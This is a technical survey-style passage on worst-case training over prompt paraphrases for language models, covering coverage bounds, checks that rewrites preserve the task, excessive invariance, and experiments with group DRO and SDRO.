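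The bound is uninformative when the gap is 1, since any two rewards differ by at most the full range. Tang and colleagues point out that the gap can be 1 whenever the pool is finite and the transformations encountered in use vary continuously, because each individual transformation then has probability zero. Text is discrete, but long prompts rarely repeat word for word. If every exact wording counts as a separate transformation, a pool of a few hundred will contain almost nothing that people type, and the gap will be close to 1. If a transformation is a template into which a company's software inserts the user's question, the gap can be zero, but it then doesn't reflect differences in how users word their questions.

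A small coverage gap does not make a policy good. Suppose a policy answers "7" to every question on a task where "7" is always wrong. Its answers never change, so it satisfies C2 with $\varepsilon=0$. If the coverage distribution matches use exactly, the transfer bound is zero, which is accurate because the policy is always wrong in both settings. Tang and colleagues stress that the proposition transfers a policy's own reward and does not compare the policy with the best one. Training a good policy still requires rewards that distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

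### Assumptions that can replace coverage

When the pool misses much of what people write, a guarantee needs some reason to believe that the model behaves similarly on unseen phrasings. For example, mean reward in use is within 0.05 of the training mean, even with a coverage gap of 1, if every phrasing met in use has a counterpart in the pool, the model's expected reward on the two never differs by more than 0.05, and the counterparts occur with their training probabilities. Results for numerical prediction have the same form. *Progression* (2024) reports that guarantees beyond the observed range of the data require limits on the functions a model may use, and describes work that bounds how steeply those functions can change. Nobody has derived an equivalent limit for prompts from the structure of a language model, so the figure of 0.05 would have to come from measurements.

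Random sampling is another reason to expect training to carry over to unseen prompts. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) assumes that the domains (data distributions) met in training and in use are drawn from the same larger distribution, and minimises a high quantile of the error across domains. If each domain is a template and the quantile is 90 per cent, the aim is a low error on all but the worst tenth of templates, weighted by how often they occur. This gives up protection against the rarest phrasings but, like the result of Dwork and colleagues on randomly drawn domains, provides some guarantee for templates not used in training.

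The same assumption makes a simple test possible. Suppose a developer draws 300 phrasings at random from those that people use, keeps them out of training, and finds that the model handles all of them. If the model failed on 1 per cent or more of phrasings, the chance of 300 successes would be at most $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 per cent. The test depends on the random draw, so 300 paraphrases from one generator would support a claim only about that generator's paraphrases.

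A model can also generalise well without any such guarantee. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes models that learned to produce random numbers from a distribution specified in the prompt. Every training prompt used the same template, so the coverage gap for any other template was 1. The experimenters then tested three changes to the prompt. They put an irrelevant sentence about the weather in front, phrased the prompt as a question, or wrote the specification in JSON, a structured data format. For all 12 models, each fine-tuned variant did better on its worst prompt version than the original model did on its best. Two of the three changes only added words around the original prompt, so this is a fairly mild test. JSON was the hardest version for the smallest Qwen models. In one of them, the error was 1.10 with JSON and between 0.53 and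 0.73 otherwise.

Consistency on training tasks may also fail to carry over to other tasks. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, fine-tuned four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from new kinds of task. One method penalized differences between a model's output probabilities under different templates. For both Llama models, this gave the lowest divergence of any method on held-out examples of the training tasks. The advantage disappeared on the new tasks, and for the smaller Llama model the method had the highest divergence of all the methods that trained on several templates. Sadrieh found that contrastive training, which pulls together the internal representations of equivalent prompts, similarly failed to transfer. The new tasks also came with new templates, so these experiments do not show how much of the effect came from unseen wording and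 how much from unseen tasks. Either way, a small $\varepsilon$ on training tasks would be weak evidence of a small $\varepsilon$ elsewhere.

### What a guarantee needs

For rewards between 0 and 1, the requirements fit into one inequality. Let $\hat v$ be the average, over a sample of tasks, of the lowest reward that the adversary found for each task. Then, with high probability,

$$\text{expected reward in use}\ \ge\ \hat v-e-a-b-s.$$

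Here $e$ is the sampling error, and $a$ is the average amount by which the adversary misses the lowest reward in the pool. The average amount by which the reward program overrates the model's responses to covered prompts is $b$, and $s$ is the share of prompts in use that fall outside the pool. The inequality also assumes that the tasks in use come from the same distribution as the sample. If $\hat v=0.90$, $e=0.05$, $a=0.03$, $b=0.02$ and $s=0.10$, the guarantee is 0.70.

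The equivalence class has to be correct. If it is too narrow, the legitimate phrasings it leaves out count towards $s$. If it is too wide, it includes rewrites that change the question, and training may teach the model to answer the changed question as if it were the original.

The reward must also be correct for every phrasing. Tang and colleagues reuse the original task's answer for each reworded prompt, which is correct only if every prompt in the class has the same meaning. Even then, an extraction program can mark a correct answer wrong because it appears in an unexpected place, and the model is then trained to fix an error it didn't make. Accepting wrong answers is worse for a guarantee, because it makes $\hat v$ too high.

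An adversary that misses the worst phrasing also makes $\hat v$ too high. Running the model on every phrasing avoids this for a finite pool, but larger sets require a search. The embedding adversary searches by taking four steps uphill from the original prompt. Tang and colleagues prove only that this kind of search improves the attack locally under smoothness conditions, so it may stop at a weak attack when a much stronger one exists elsewhere in the ball.

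Too little data makes $e$ large. By the earlier calculation, 738 fresh tasks are enough for $e=0.05$ with 95 per cent confidence, but the model must not have trained on them, because training scores can be very misleading. Sagawa and colleagues used group DRO to train a model to recognise hair colour in photographs. It was right on nearly every training image in every group, but on new images its accuracy in the worst group was 41.1 per cent. A much stronger penalty on large parameters, which stopped the model from fitting its training data perfectly, raised this to 86.7 per cent. Large models can memorise the worst group as easily as the others, so a good worst-case score in training may not hold even for new examples from the same groups.

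The remaining term is for coverage. Without further assumptions, the inequality subtracts all of $s$, since the model could fail on every prompt outside the pool. If there is good reason to think that the reward for an unseen phrasing is at most 0.2 below the reward for the worst covered phrasing of the same task, the deduction shrinks from $s$ to $0.2s$, and the guarantee in the example rises from 0.70 to 0.78. More tasks, a more thorough search and careful checking of rewards reduce the other three terms, but a developer cannot learn from them what people will write. A developer can estimate $s$ from records of real prompts, but the estimate remains valid only while people keep phrasing their requests the same way.

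## Checking that a rewrite preserves the task

A guarantee for rewritten prompts holds only if each rewrite has the same correct answer as the original. A language model often writes these rewrites, and some of them change the task. A few such mistakes do limited harm when training averages over rewrites, but much more when an adversary searches for the rewrite on which the model scores worst.

### When small rewordings add up

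Under an equivalence relation, every input is equivalent to itself. If $x$ is equivalent to $y$, then $y$ is equivalent to $x$. If $x$ is equivalent to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, then $x$ is equivalent to $z$. This last property, transitivity, lets us sort inputs into classes that do not overlap.

"Has the same correct answer as" is transitive, but "is close in meaning to" is not. If two inputs count as close when the distance between them is at most $\varepsilon$, a chain of $k$ acceptable steps can end $k\varepsilon$ from where it began. For example:

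1. How can I lower my blood pressure quickly?
2. What lowers blood pressure quickly?
3. What makes blood pressure fall quickly?
4. What causes a sudden fall in blood pressure?

The first question asks for remedies, and the last asks for causes such as bleeding or dehydration. Someone who compared each question only with the one before it might still accept every step.

Strict definitions of paraphrase avoid this, but they are hard to apply. *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (2009) describes paraphrase as entailment in both directions, so that each text follows from the other given the same background knowledge. This relation is transitive as long as every text has one fixed meaning. Because sentences out of context are often ambiguous, the survey also considers a looser definition, which requires only that some possible readings match. The looser relation is not transitive,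 as an example from *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) shows. "We met at the club" can mean that we met at a nightclub or at a sports club, so under the looser definition it is a paraphrase of both, although the two are not paraphrases of each other.

The definition in *Reluctant Paraphrase* is looser still. It requires only that one sentence be true in every situation where the other is. "My dog is sick" is then a paraphrase of both "My chihuahua is sick" and "My greyhound is sick", so two paraphrasing steps can change one breed to another. *A Multi-cascaded Model with Data Augmentation for Enhanced Paraphrase Detection* (2019) treats paraphrase as an equivalence relation and creates extra training pairs by following chains of labelled ones. If a developer builds classes by joining pairs in this way, one loose link can merge two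 different requests into a single class.

Results differ on how far repeated paraphrasing drifts from the original text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models repeatedly rephrased 30 news documents, with instructions to preserve the full meaning. Similarity to the original fell quickly, and fastest when three different models took turns. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, for most models, similarity dropped at the first rewrite and then stayed roughly level, with a slight alternation from one step to the next. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) found both patterns when models chose their words partly at random. These experiments measured text similarity, which doesn't reliably show whether the correct answer has stayed the same. Comparing each rewrite with the original is safer than comparing it with the previous rewrite.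 If that comparison establishes that the correct answer is unchanged, any two accepted rewrites also have the same correct answer.

### Equivalence depends on the task

A change of tone does not affect the answer to a sum, so "I'm begging you, what is 17 plus 25?" still has the answer 42. The possible causes are likewise the same for "What can cause a lump in the neck?" and "I've found a lump in my neck and I'm terrified. What can cause it?", but a good reply to the second question would also acknowledge the fear and explain when to see a doctor. The two questions belong in the same class if the reward depends only on the list of causes, but not if it depends on the whole reply.

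Sometimes a difference in meaning does not matter to the task. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) classifies "I want some fresh air" and "Could you open the window?" as non-paraphrases, even though a speaker can use either to get the window opened. A household robot should respond to both in the same way, but a translation program should translate them differently.

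Checking a rewrite is harder when the task is to classify harmful text. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, trained guard models, which rate the safety of another model's responses, to give similar scores to paraphrases. One of their examples pairs "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" with "They should go back to their own country." The first describes a legal duty in neutral terms, while the second is a familiar taunt against immigrants. On a scale where 1 is safe, one guard model scored them 0.50 and 0.02 before training, and 0.19 and 0.06 afterwards. The training narrowed a gap that may have been partly justified.

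Changing a single term can change the meaning of a technical request. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) includes rewritten descriptions of settings for software tools that AI agents use. One rewrite replaced "standard deviation" with "variance measure". The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so an agent could return 9 where the user wanted 3. A language model judged a sample of these rewrites and gave none of them either of the two lowest scores, which indicate that the intent has shifted or broken.

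An open-ended request may have many acceptable replies. Two prompts don't count as the same task just because they share one, since that relation is not transitive. One reply might suit the first and second prompts, and another the second and third, while no reply suits both the first and third. Reusing the same reward for two prompts is safe only if they have exactly the same acceptable replies.

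### How developers check rewrites

Developers commonly check a rewrite in three ways. An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from the other, and running it in both directions approximates the strict definition of paraphrase. A language-model judge labels the two texts as the same task or different tasks. People can also review the pairs, but this is slow and expensive, so developers generally use human review to test the automatic checks on a sample.

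Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used all three in *Same Question, Different Answers*. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote factual and mathematical questions, and a filter removed rewrites that shared too many words with the original. The same model then judged whether each remaining rewrite asked for exactly the same information, and an entailment model had to give a score of at least 0.75 in both directions. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs that passed both checks agreed that the questions asked the same thing in 92 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

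Other audits differ in what they count as a mistake. *Brittlebench* (2026) covers six benchmarks and four kinds of prompt change. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the numbers in each rewrite with those in the original. For *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), people inspected rewritten science questions from three models. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that make other models answer factual questions wrongly.

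| Audit | Rewrites checked | Checker | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brittlebench | 2,400 | Language model | 0.2% |
| Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought | 400 | Comparison of numbers | 3.25% |
| Faghih and colleagues | About 1,250, after filtering | People | 2–8% |
| InfiniteScienceGym | 50 from each of three models | People | 4%, 22% and 38% |
| Yu and colleagues | Rewrites of 100 questions | People | 17% |

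How often rewrites preserve the task depends heavily on the model that writes them. In *InfiniteScienceGym*, GPT-OSS 20B had the lowest failure rate and Gemma 3 27B the highest, but at least 94 per cent of every model's rewrites were fluent, so fluency is no sign of accuracy. Yu and colleagues used a language model to judge rewrites from several generators. Qwen3-8B's rewrites passed 98.7 per cent of the time, largely because they changed little. Qwen2.5-3B varied its wording much more, and only 64.7 per cent of its rewrites passed. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, varied its wording almost as much as Qwen2.5-3B, yet 96.4 per cent of its rewrites passed, so better generators can reduce the trade-off between variety and accuracy.

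Comparing the numbers in a rewrite with those in the original takes little compute but misses many mistakes, such as "at least five" becoming "more than five". *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought* also describes a rewrite that keeps the answer but does part of the calculation, changing "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" to "the remaining 3". An adversary looking for hard rewrites would seldom choose an easier version like this, but it raises a model's average score. Eight questions in the same audit had rewordings identical to the original, which makes a model look more consistent than it is.

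*SPARTA* (2025) reports that language-model judges are often too lenient, accepting rewrites so long or abstract that they resemble riddles. To address this, it accepted only rewrites that received the highest score on the judge's scale and filtered out those too far in meaning from the original.

A judge's error rate also depends on which pairs it judges. Pinneri and Louizos tested theirs, the small model Qwen 1.5 4B, on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64 per cent of the pairs it accepted met the standard of "very similar". Their figures imply that the judge accepted 57 per cent of the good pairs and about 10 per cent of the bad ones. If 5 per cent of a generator's rewrites are bad, filtering at these rates leaves about 1 per cent bad. But many bad pairs in such a test are obviously different, while bad rewrites tend to be near misses. If the judge accepted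 half of the near misses, the share of bad rewrites would fall only from 5 to 4.4 per cent. Accepting only the judge's most confident decisions raised the share of good pairs among those accepted to 92 per cent, but it also rejected more than 93 per cent of all the good pairs.

### How the worst case magnifies mistakes

If 5 per cent of rewrites change the correct answer, and these mistakes occur independently, a set of ten rewrites has a 40 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake ($1-0.95^{10}\approx0.40$). The table gives the same calculation for other error rates and set sizes.

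| Rewrites that change the answer | Set of 5 | Set of 10 | Set of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 17% | 61% | 84% | 98% |

The adversary tends to select rewrites that change the question, because training scores every rewrite against the original answer and so gives the lowest reward to a model that correctly answers the changed question. If 5 per cent of rewrites change the question, 5 per cent of the training signal is wrong under augmentation, but up to 40 per cent of tasks can give a wrong signal when the adversary picks the worst of ten rewrites. To keep that figure below 5 per cent, only about 0.5 per cent of rewrites could change the question.

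The scores are also misleading, because a model that answers every question correctly as written would have a worst-case score of only 0.60, while a model that always gives the original answer would score 1. The objective therefore rewards the model for giving the original answer even when the question has changed. Tang and colleagues encountered input changes like these, which altered the task.

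The 40 per cent figure is lower if mistakes cluster. Some questions are harder to reword than others, and if all the mistakes fell on the same 5 per cent of questions, only 5 per cent of the sets would be affected. The adversary is also less likely to select a bad rewrite while the model still fails on many valid ones, so the problem should grow as the model improves.

A softer adversary limits the damage from a bad rewrite. Suppose one of ten copies is a bad rewrite with a loss of 1, and the other nine each have a loss of 0.1. Under Yi and colleagues' weighting, the bad copy gets a weight of 0.21 when the penalty constant is 1, compared with 0.10 under equal weights. When the constant is 0.1, it gets almost all the weight. But a softer adversary also protects less against rare, difficult rewrites that are valid, because the weights depend only on the loss, and a valid rewrite gets the same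 weight as a bad one with the same loss.

Another option is to check only the rewrites that the adversary selects. This takes about one careful check per task instead of ten, plus another whenever a selected rewrite fails and the next-worst one replaces it. The adversary's choices change as the model changes, so the checks must continue during training.

### Excessive invariance

Research on images had already shown that when robustness training covers inputs with different correct answers, it can make a model insensitive to changes that alter the correct answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gave the first full account. It followed a shorter paper by several of the same researchers, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues,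 2019).

Let $\mathcal{O}(x)$ be the label that people give to an input $x$, and let $f$ be a classifier that labels $x$ correctly. An adversary may change $x$ into any $x^*$ within distance $\varepsilon$. The classifier is too sensitive if its output changes although the correct label does not:

$$f(x^*)\ne f(x)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{O}(x^*)=\mathcal{O}(x).$$

It is too invariant if its output stays the same although the correct label changes:

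$$f(x^*)=f(x)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{O}(x^*)\ne\mathcal{O}(x).$$

Robustness training requires the same output for every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of an input $x$. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change to $x$ that alters the correct label. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the training objective requires a wrong answer on some inputs, and if it is smaller, training leaves out any input that has the same label but is farther than $\varepsilon$ from $x$. When some input with the same label is farther than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ from $x$, no choice of $\varepsilon$ avoids both errors. This happens when distance is measured by the number of changed words, because deleting "not" changes one word and a faithful paraphrase can change several.

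A better measure of distance would avoid the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the task itself (Lemma 4). If inputs with the same label are always closer together than inputs with different labels, we can keep one labelled example of each class and give any new input the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides a perfect distance, which is 0 for two inputs with the same label and 1 otherwise.

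This result is less of an obstacle for paraphrases, because it concerns a distance that is correct for every pair of inputs, and a developer only needs to compare an original with its rewrites. A reader can tell that "What is 17 times 24?" and "Multiply 17 by 24" have the same answer without calculating it. Recognising that "What is 400 plus 8?" also has that answer requires solving both problems, but a paraphrase generator is unlikely to produce that question as a rewrite.

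Tramèr and colleagues tested their argument on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, a program found an image of a different digit that looked similar after small rotations, shifts and other harmless changes. It then altered the original to look more like that image, within a fixed limit. Forty people labelled the results. An attack counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new digit.

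When the program could change only a few pixels, typically about 25, it succeeded on 55 per cent of the images. When it could change the brightness of every pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, it succeeded on 21 per cent. Raising the limit to 0.4 increased this to 37 per cent. One of the researchers also altered fifty images by hand within the 0.4 limit and succeeded on 88 per cent of them.

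The researchers then gave models the images that people now labelled differently. On those with a few changed pixels, an ordinary network agreed with the new human label 80 per cent of the time, while five models designed for robustness agreed between 27 and 58 per cent of the time. On those made with the brightness limit of 0.3, the ordinary network agreed 33 per cent of the time and the robust ones between 0 and 19 per cent. In a further experiment, the more strongly the researchers trained a model to resist small changes, the less it agreed with people.

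A guarantee that a model's output will not change is useful only where the correct answer does not change. One model's developers had proved that, for at least 87 per cent of test images, it would keep the original label under any brightness change of up to 0.4. The proof was correct, and the model gave the original label for 96 per cent of the 100 automatically altered images. But it agreed with people on only 63 per cent of these images and 12 per cent of the handmade ones.

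Ordinary test accuracy can fail to reveal the problem. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial dataset in which the true label $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One feature always equals $z/2$, and another usually equals $z$. A change of just over 0.5 can reverse the first feature, so a model that must withstand changes of up to 0.99 has to rely on the second. If the second feature matches the label in 95 per cent of a tidied dataset but only about 50 per cent of cases elsewhere, the model is 95 per cent accurate on the dataset, even under attack, but little better than guessing elsewhere. Similarly, a language model that ignores "not" can get a perfect score on test questions that include no negated versions.

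### Evidence from text

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) found the same trade-off in two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. A synonym attack replaces words with near-synonyms and succeeds if the model changes its answer. An antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the model keeps its answer.

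Chen and colleagues first used SAFER, a robustness method that randomly substitutes synonyms during training. The table also includes A2T, another form of adversarial training, and one version of their own method, which also trains on antonyms.

| Training of BERT | Accuracy | Synonym attacks that succeed | Antonym attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
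| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER made the model much more robust to synonyms and somewhat more likely to overlook antonyms, but barely changed its ordinary accuracy. For RoBERTa, the success rate of antonym attacks rose more, from 56 to 67 per cent. But A2T made synonym attacks on BERT less successful without making antonym attacks more successful, so the trade-off is avoidable at moderate levels of robustness.

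These success rates are approximate because an antonym does not always change the correct answer and a synonym sometimes does. Chen and colleagues give the example of "race", which can mean a competition but does not in "the whole race of human kind".

Even without robustness training, current language models can also give too little weight to a fact that should matter. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models what to deal with first in simple emergencies. In one scene, a cat jumps safely onto a carpet while a porcelain cup falls towards a hard floor. In another, the cat falls from a high balcony and the cup falls into a padded box. When only the object was in danger, GPT-5.6 Sol put the person or animal first in 31 per cent of its responses, while people never did. When only the person or animal was in danger, it put them first in all of its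 responses. Li and colleagues do not claim that saving the object is morally right, and the models clearly responded to the facts to some extent. But a test containing only scenes where the person or animal was in danger would have missed the difference between models and people.

### Can better classes solve the problem?

If every input in a class has the same correct answer, keeping the answer constant within the class cannot cause an error. The conflict that Tramèr and colleagues describe arises when sets are too wide and include inputs with different correct answers. This is a good reason to build classes from checked rewrites instead of a simple distance. But a strict check also rejects some valid rewrites and tends to accept near copies of the original, so the guarantee covers fewer of the prompts used in practice.

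Correct classes may also not be enough, because a model can become invariant to changes outside the class it was trained on. Tramèr and colleagues found that models trained to withstand brightness changes of up to 0.2 were more vulnerable than an ordinary model to label-changing attacks of 0.3 and above. Even training with a limit of 0.1 did harm. Chen and colleagues used synonym sets that mostly preserved meaning, but the model still became less sensitive to antonyms.

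Training with a wider variety of valid transformations can help. When Tramèr and colleagues added rotations and shifts to robustness training, the models agreed with people more often, because it was harder for them to rely on accidental features. The ones trained against large brightness changes still did worse than an ordinary model.

Also training on rewrites that change the meaning addresses the problem more directly. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, training on both kinds of rewrite reduced both kinds of error compared with normal training, without reducing accuracy. But it provided less than half of the protection against synonyms that SAFER had. The antonyms in training and testing came from the same dictionary, so the result does not show that the model would respond correctly to a changed number, date or condition.

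*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) describes earlier work that used small label-changing edits as test cases because they mark where the correct answer changes. Such edits take more work to use in training than paraphrases, since a question whose meaning has changed needs a new answer, while a paraphrase can reuse the original. Chen and colleagues avoided the need for new answers by training the model to represent the original and edited sentences differently, which teaches it that the difference matters but not what the correct label for the edited sentence is.

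## Experiments that train on the worst of a listed set

The repeated game between ERM and an adversary takes too much compute for a large model. So experimenters who can list the groups or rewrites in advance either adjust one model a little at each step or keep the model fixed and choose among finished prompts.

### The group DRO algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues keep one weight for each group, with all weights equal at the start. Each training step then has four parts:

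1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with every group equally likely, and pick a training example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss $\ell$ on the example, and multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
4. Change the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight:

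$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell.$$

For simplicity, this example updates all the groups at once. Three groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0, and the step size is 1. We multiply the first two weights by $e^{0.2}=1.22$ and the third by $e^{1}=2.72$, then divide all three by their sum, which gives about 0.24, 0.24 and 0.53. If the losses stayed the same, the third group's weight would be 0.71 after two steps and 0.96 after five. In real training, its loss falls as its weight grows, and the weights stop changing once the losses are equal.

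An earlier version of the algorithm put all the weight on whichever group then had the highest average loss. Sagawa and colleagues found this unstable in some settings, so they adjust the weights gradually instead. The extra bookkeeping adds less than 5 per cent to the running time.

They also prove that the algorithm approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss, with an error bound after $T$ steps that is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ and, apart from a logarithmic factor, to the number of groups. Ten times as many groups can therefore require about a hundred times as many steps. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* includes a bound for the version that updates every group at each step. That bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of groups, but each step needs a loss estimate for every group. Both proofs assume that the loss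 is a convex function of the parameters, which is false for neural networks, so the evidence for using the algorithm on them comes from experiments.

Even when each template is its own group, the algorithm never compares rewrites of the same question, so it cannot choose the worst wording for each question.

### When the model memorises every group

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the right answer. In Waterbirds, which they constructed, water birds mostly appear against water and land birds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird against land. The hair-colour task uses CelebA, where 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. The sentence-pair task with negation words uses MultiNLI.

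With either objective, models trained until the loss stopped falling were right on at least 99 per cent of the training examples in every group. The table gives accuracy on new examples from the worst group.

| Dataset | ERM, full training | Group DRO, full training | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
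| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

After full training on CelebA, the two objectives gave equally poor accuracy on the rare group, although average accuracy was about 95 per cent. Both training losses were close to zero, so the worst-case objective had little left to improve. Stopping early prevents the model from fitting every example, and the two objectives then lead to different errors. With early stopping on CelebA, the ERM model classified 14 per cent of the rare group's training examples correctly, compared with 85 per cent for group DRO, but group DRO's average test accuracy was between 0.6 and 2.8 points lower.

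The 63-point gap on CelebA overstates group DRO's advantage, because ERM did worse with early stopping than after full training. In another comparison, Sagawa and colleagues chose the training length and the penalty on large parameters separately for each method, using worst-group accuracy on validation data. They also included a simpler alternative, which draws examples from all groups equally often and minimises the average loss.

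| Dataset | ERM | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, equal sampling achieved most of the improvement, and group DRO's further gains of 3 to 6 points are at most about twice the statistical uncertainty. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM, and group DRO beat equal sampling by 13 points. Equal weights can fail when some groups are harder to learn than others. When the loss is not convex, there may be no fixed weights that work. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points where the lowest possible worst-case loss is 0.6, but minimizing any weighted average of the losses gives a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

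These experiments did not include augmentation, and equal sampling is the closest comparison. The test examples were new but came from the same groups as the training examples, so the results are evidence only about new tasks in familiar wordings.

A model that has memorised the answers to ten phrasings of each of 5,000 questions satisfies the worst-case objective on those questions, whichever objective it was trained with, but it may still fail on the worst phrasing of a new question. The developer has to stop training before the model fits everything to benefit from the worst-case objective, and should choose the stopping point by the worst-case score on held-out questions. For the language task, early stopping worked, but a stronger penalty on large parameters did not.

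Because small groups are easier to memorise, Sagawa and colleagues also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant chosen on validation data. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent. The added term would make no difference for a pool in which every question appears in every template, because the groups would all be the same size and so have the same amount added to their losses.

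### Later changes to group DRO

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reviews later work, much of which is designed to work without these labels. Some methods, for instance, treat examples with a high loss as a minority group and then apply group DRO to the inferred groups. Other methods train with ordinary ERM and then retrain only the last layer on balanced data. This can work because ERM often learns the useful features but gives them too little weight.

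Jo and colleagues address a different weakness. Group DRO allows the proportions of the groups to change but assumes that the training examples in each group represent it well. That assumption is least likely to hold for a small group. For example, a group labelled "informal wording" might consist of emails in the training data but text messages in use. They therefore let the adversary also shift each example's internal representation by up to $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, so the limit for a group with 100 examples is ten times as large as for one with 10,000. The algorithm first shifts the representation in the direction that raises the loss, then uses the higher loss to update the group's weight and the model.

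They report that existing methods fail badly when the minority group's test images differ in kind from its training images, even if only the dataset split changes, while their own method remains accurate. The experiments use group labels and image backgrounds, not paraphrases, but the weakness would apply equally to a group of rewrites that all come from one generator.

### Choosing the hardest rewrite of a sentence

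*Semantically Distributed Robust Optimization for Vision-and-Language Inference* (Gokhale, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to worst-case training over wordings. Its models predict whether a sentence about a pair of images or a video clip is true. A program rewrites the sentence in 13 ways. Six are meant to preserve its meaning, such as replacing words with synonyms or translating the sentence into Russian and back. The other seven are meant to reverse its truth, such as inserting "not" or swapping subject and object, so the correct label flips.

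The method, SDRO, replaces a fixed share of the training sentences with difficult rewrites after each pass through the data. The share was 20 or 40 per cent, depending on the dataset. There are two rules for selecting the rewrites:

- The sample-wise rule computes the loss on all the rewrites of a sentence and keeps the one with the highest loss.
- The group-wise rule gives every transformation the same number of places and fills them with the sentences on which that transformation causes the highest loss. With 86,000 training sentences and a share of 20 per cent, each of the 13 transformations gets about 1,300 places.

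Gokhale and colleagues introduced the group-wise rule because the sample-wise rule can fill the training set with one or two transformations that are hard for nearly every sentence. Neither rule implements their written objective, in which an adversary picks one transformation for all sentences. The sample-wise rule picks the worst transformation for each sentence separately. The group-wise rule uses all the transformations in equal shares, as augmentation might, and chooses only which sentences to transform.

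They tested SDRO on NLVR2, which uses pairs of images; VIOLIN, which uses film and television clips; and the yes-or-no questions of a visual question-answering dataset. The results below are for NLVR2 with VILLA, the strongest model they tried on it. Each figure for rewrites is an average over the transformations.

| Training | Original sentences | Rewrites with the same meaning | Rewrites with reversed meaning |
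|---|---|---|---|
| No rewrites | 78.4% | 73.2% | 34.2% |
| Both kinds: augmentation | 78.3% | 72.1% | 84.4% |
| Both kinds: SDRO, sample-wise | 79.2% | 69.2% | 67.4% |
| Both kinds: SDRO, group-wise | 79.4% | 68.7% | 84.5% |
| Same meaning only: augmentation | 76.1% | 74.9% | 35.8% |
| Same meaning only: SDRO, sample-wise | 79.8% | 76.9% | 30.7% |
| Same meaning only: SDRO, group-wise | 79.5% | 75.7% | 33.0% |

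When training used both kinds of rewrite, SDRO improved accuracy on the original sentences, and its group-wise version beat augmentation on them by 0.9 to 3.0 points in all seven combinations of model and dataset. But both versions of SDRO were less robust to rewording than augmentation, with lower accuracy on rewrites with the same meaning in all seven combinations. With VILLA on NLVR2, both versions did worse on these rewrites than the model that had never trained on any.

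The outcome was better when training used only rewrites that preserve the meaning. The sample-wise rule then beat augmentation by 2.0 points on such rewrites and by 3.7 points on the original sentences. This is the most direct support in these experiments for worst-case selection over augmentation, although it comes from one model and one dataset. The same model was also the least accurate on sentences with reversed meaning, at 30.7 per cent compared with 34.2 per cent when trained without rewrites, which is the pattern excessive invariance would produce.

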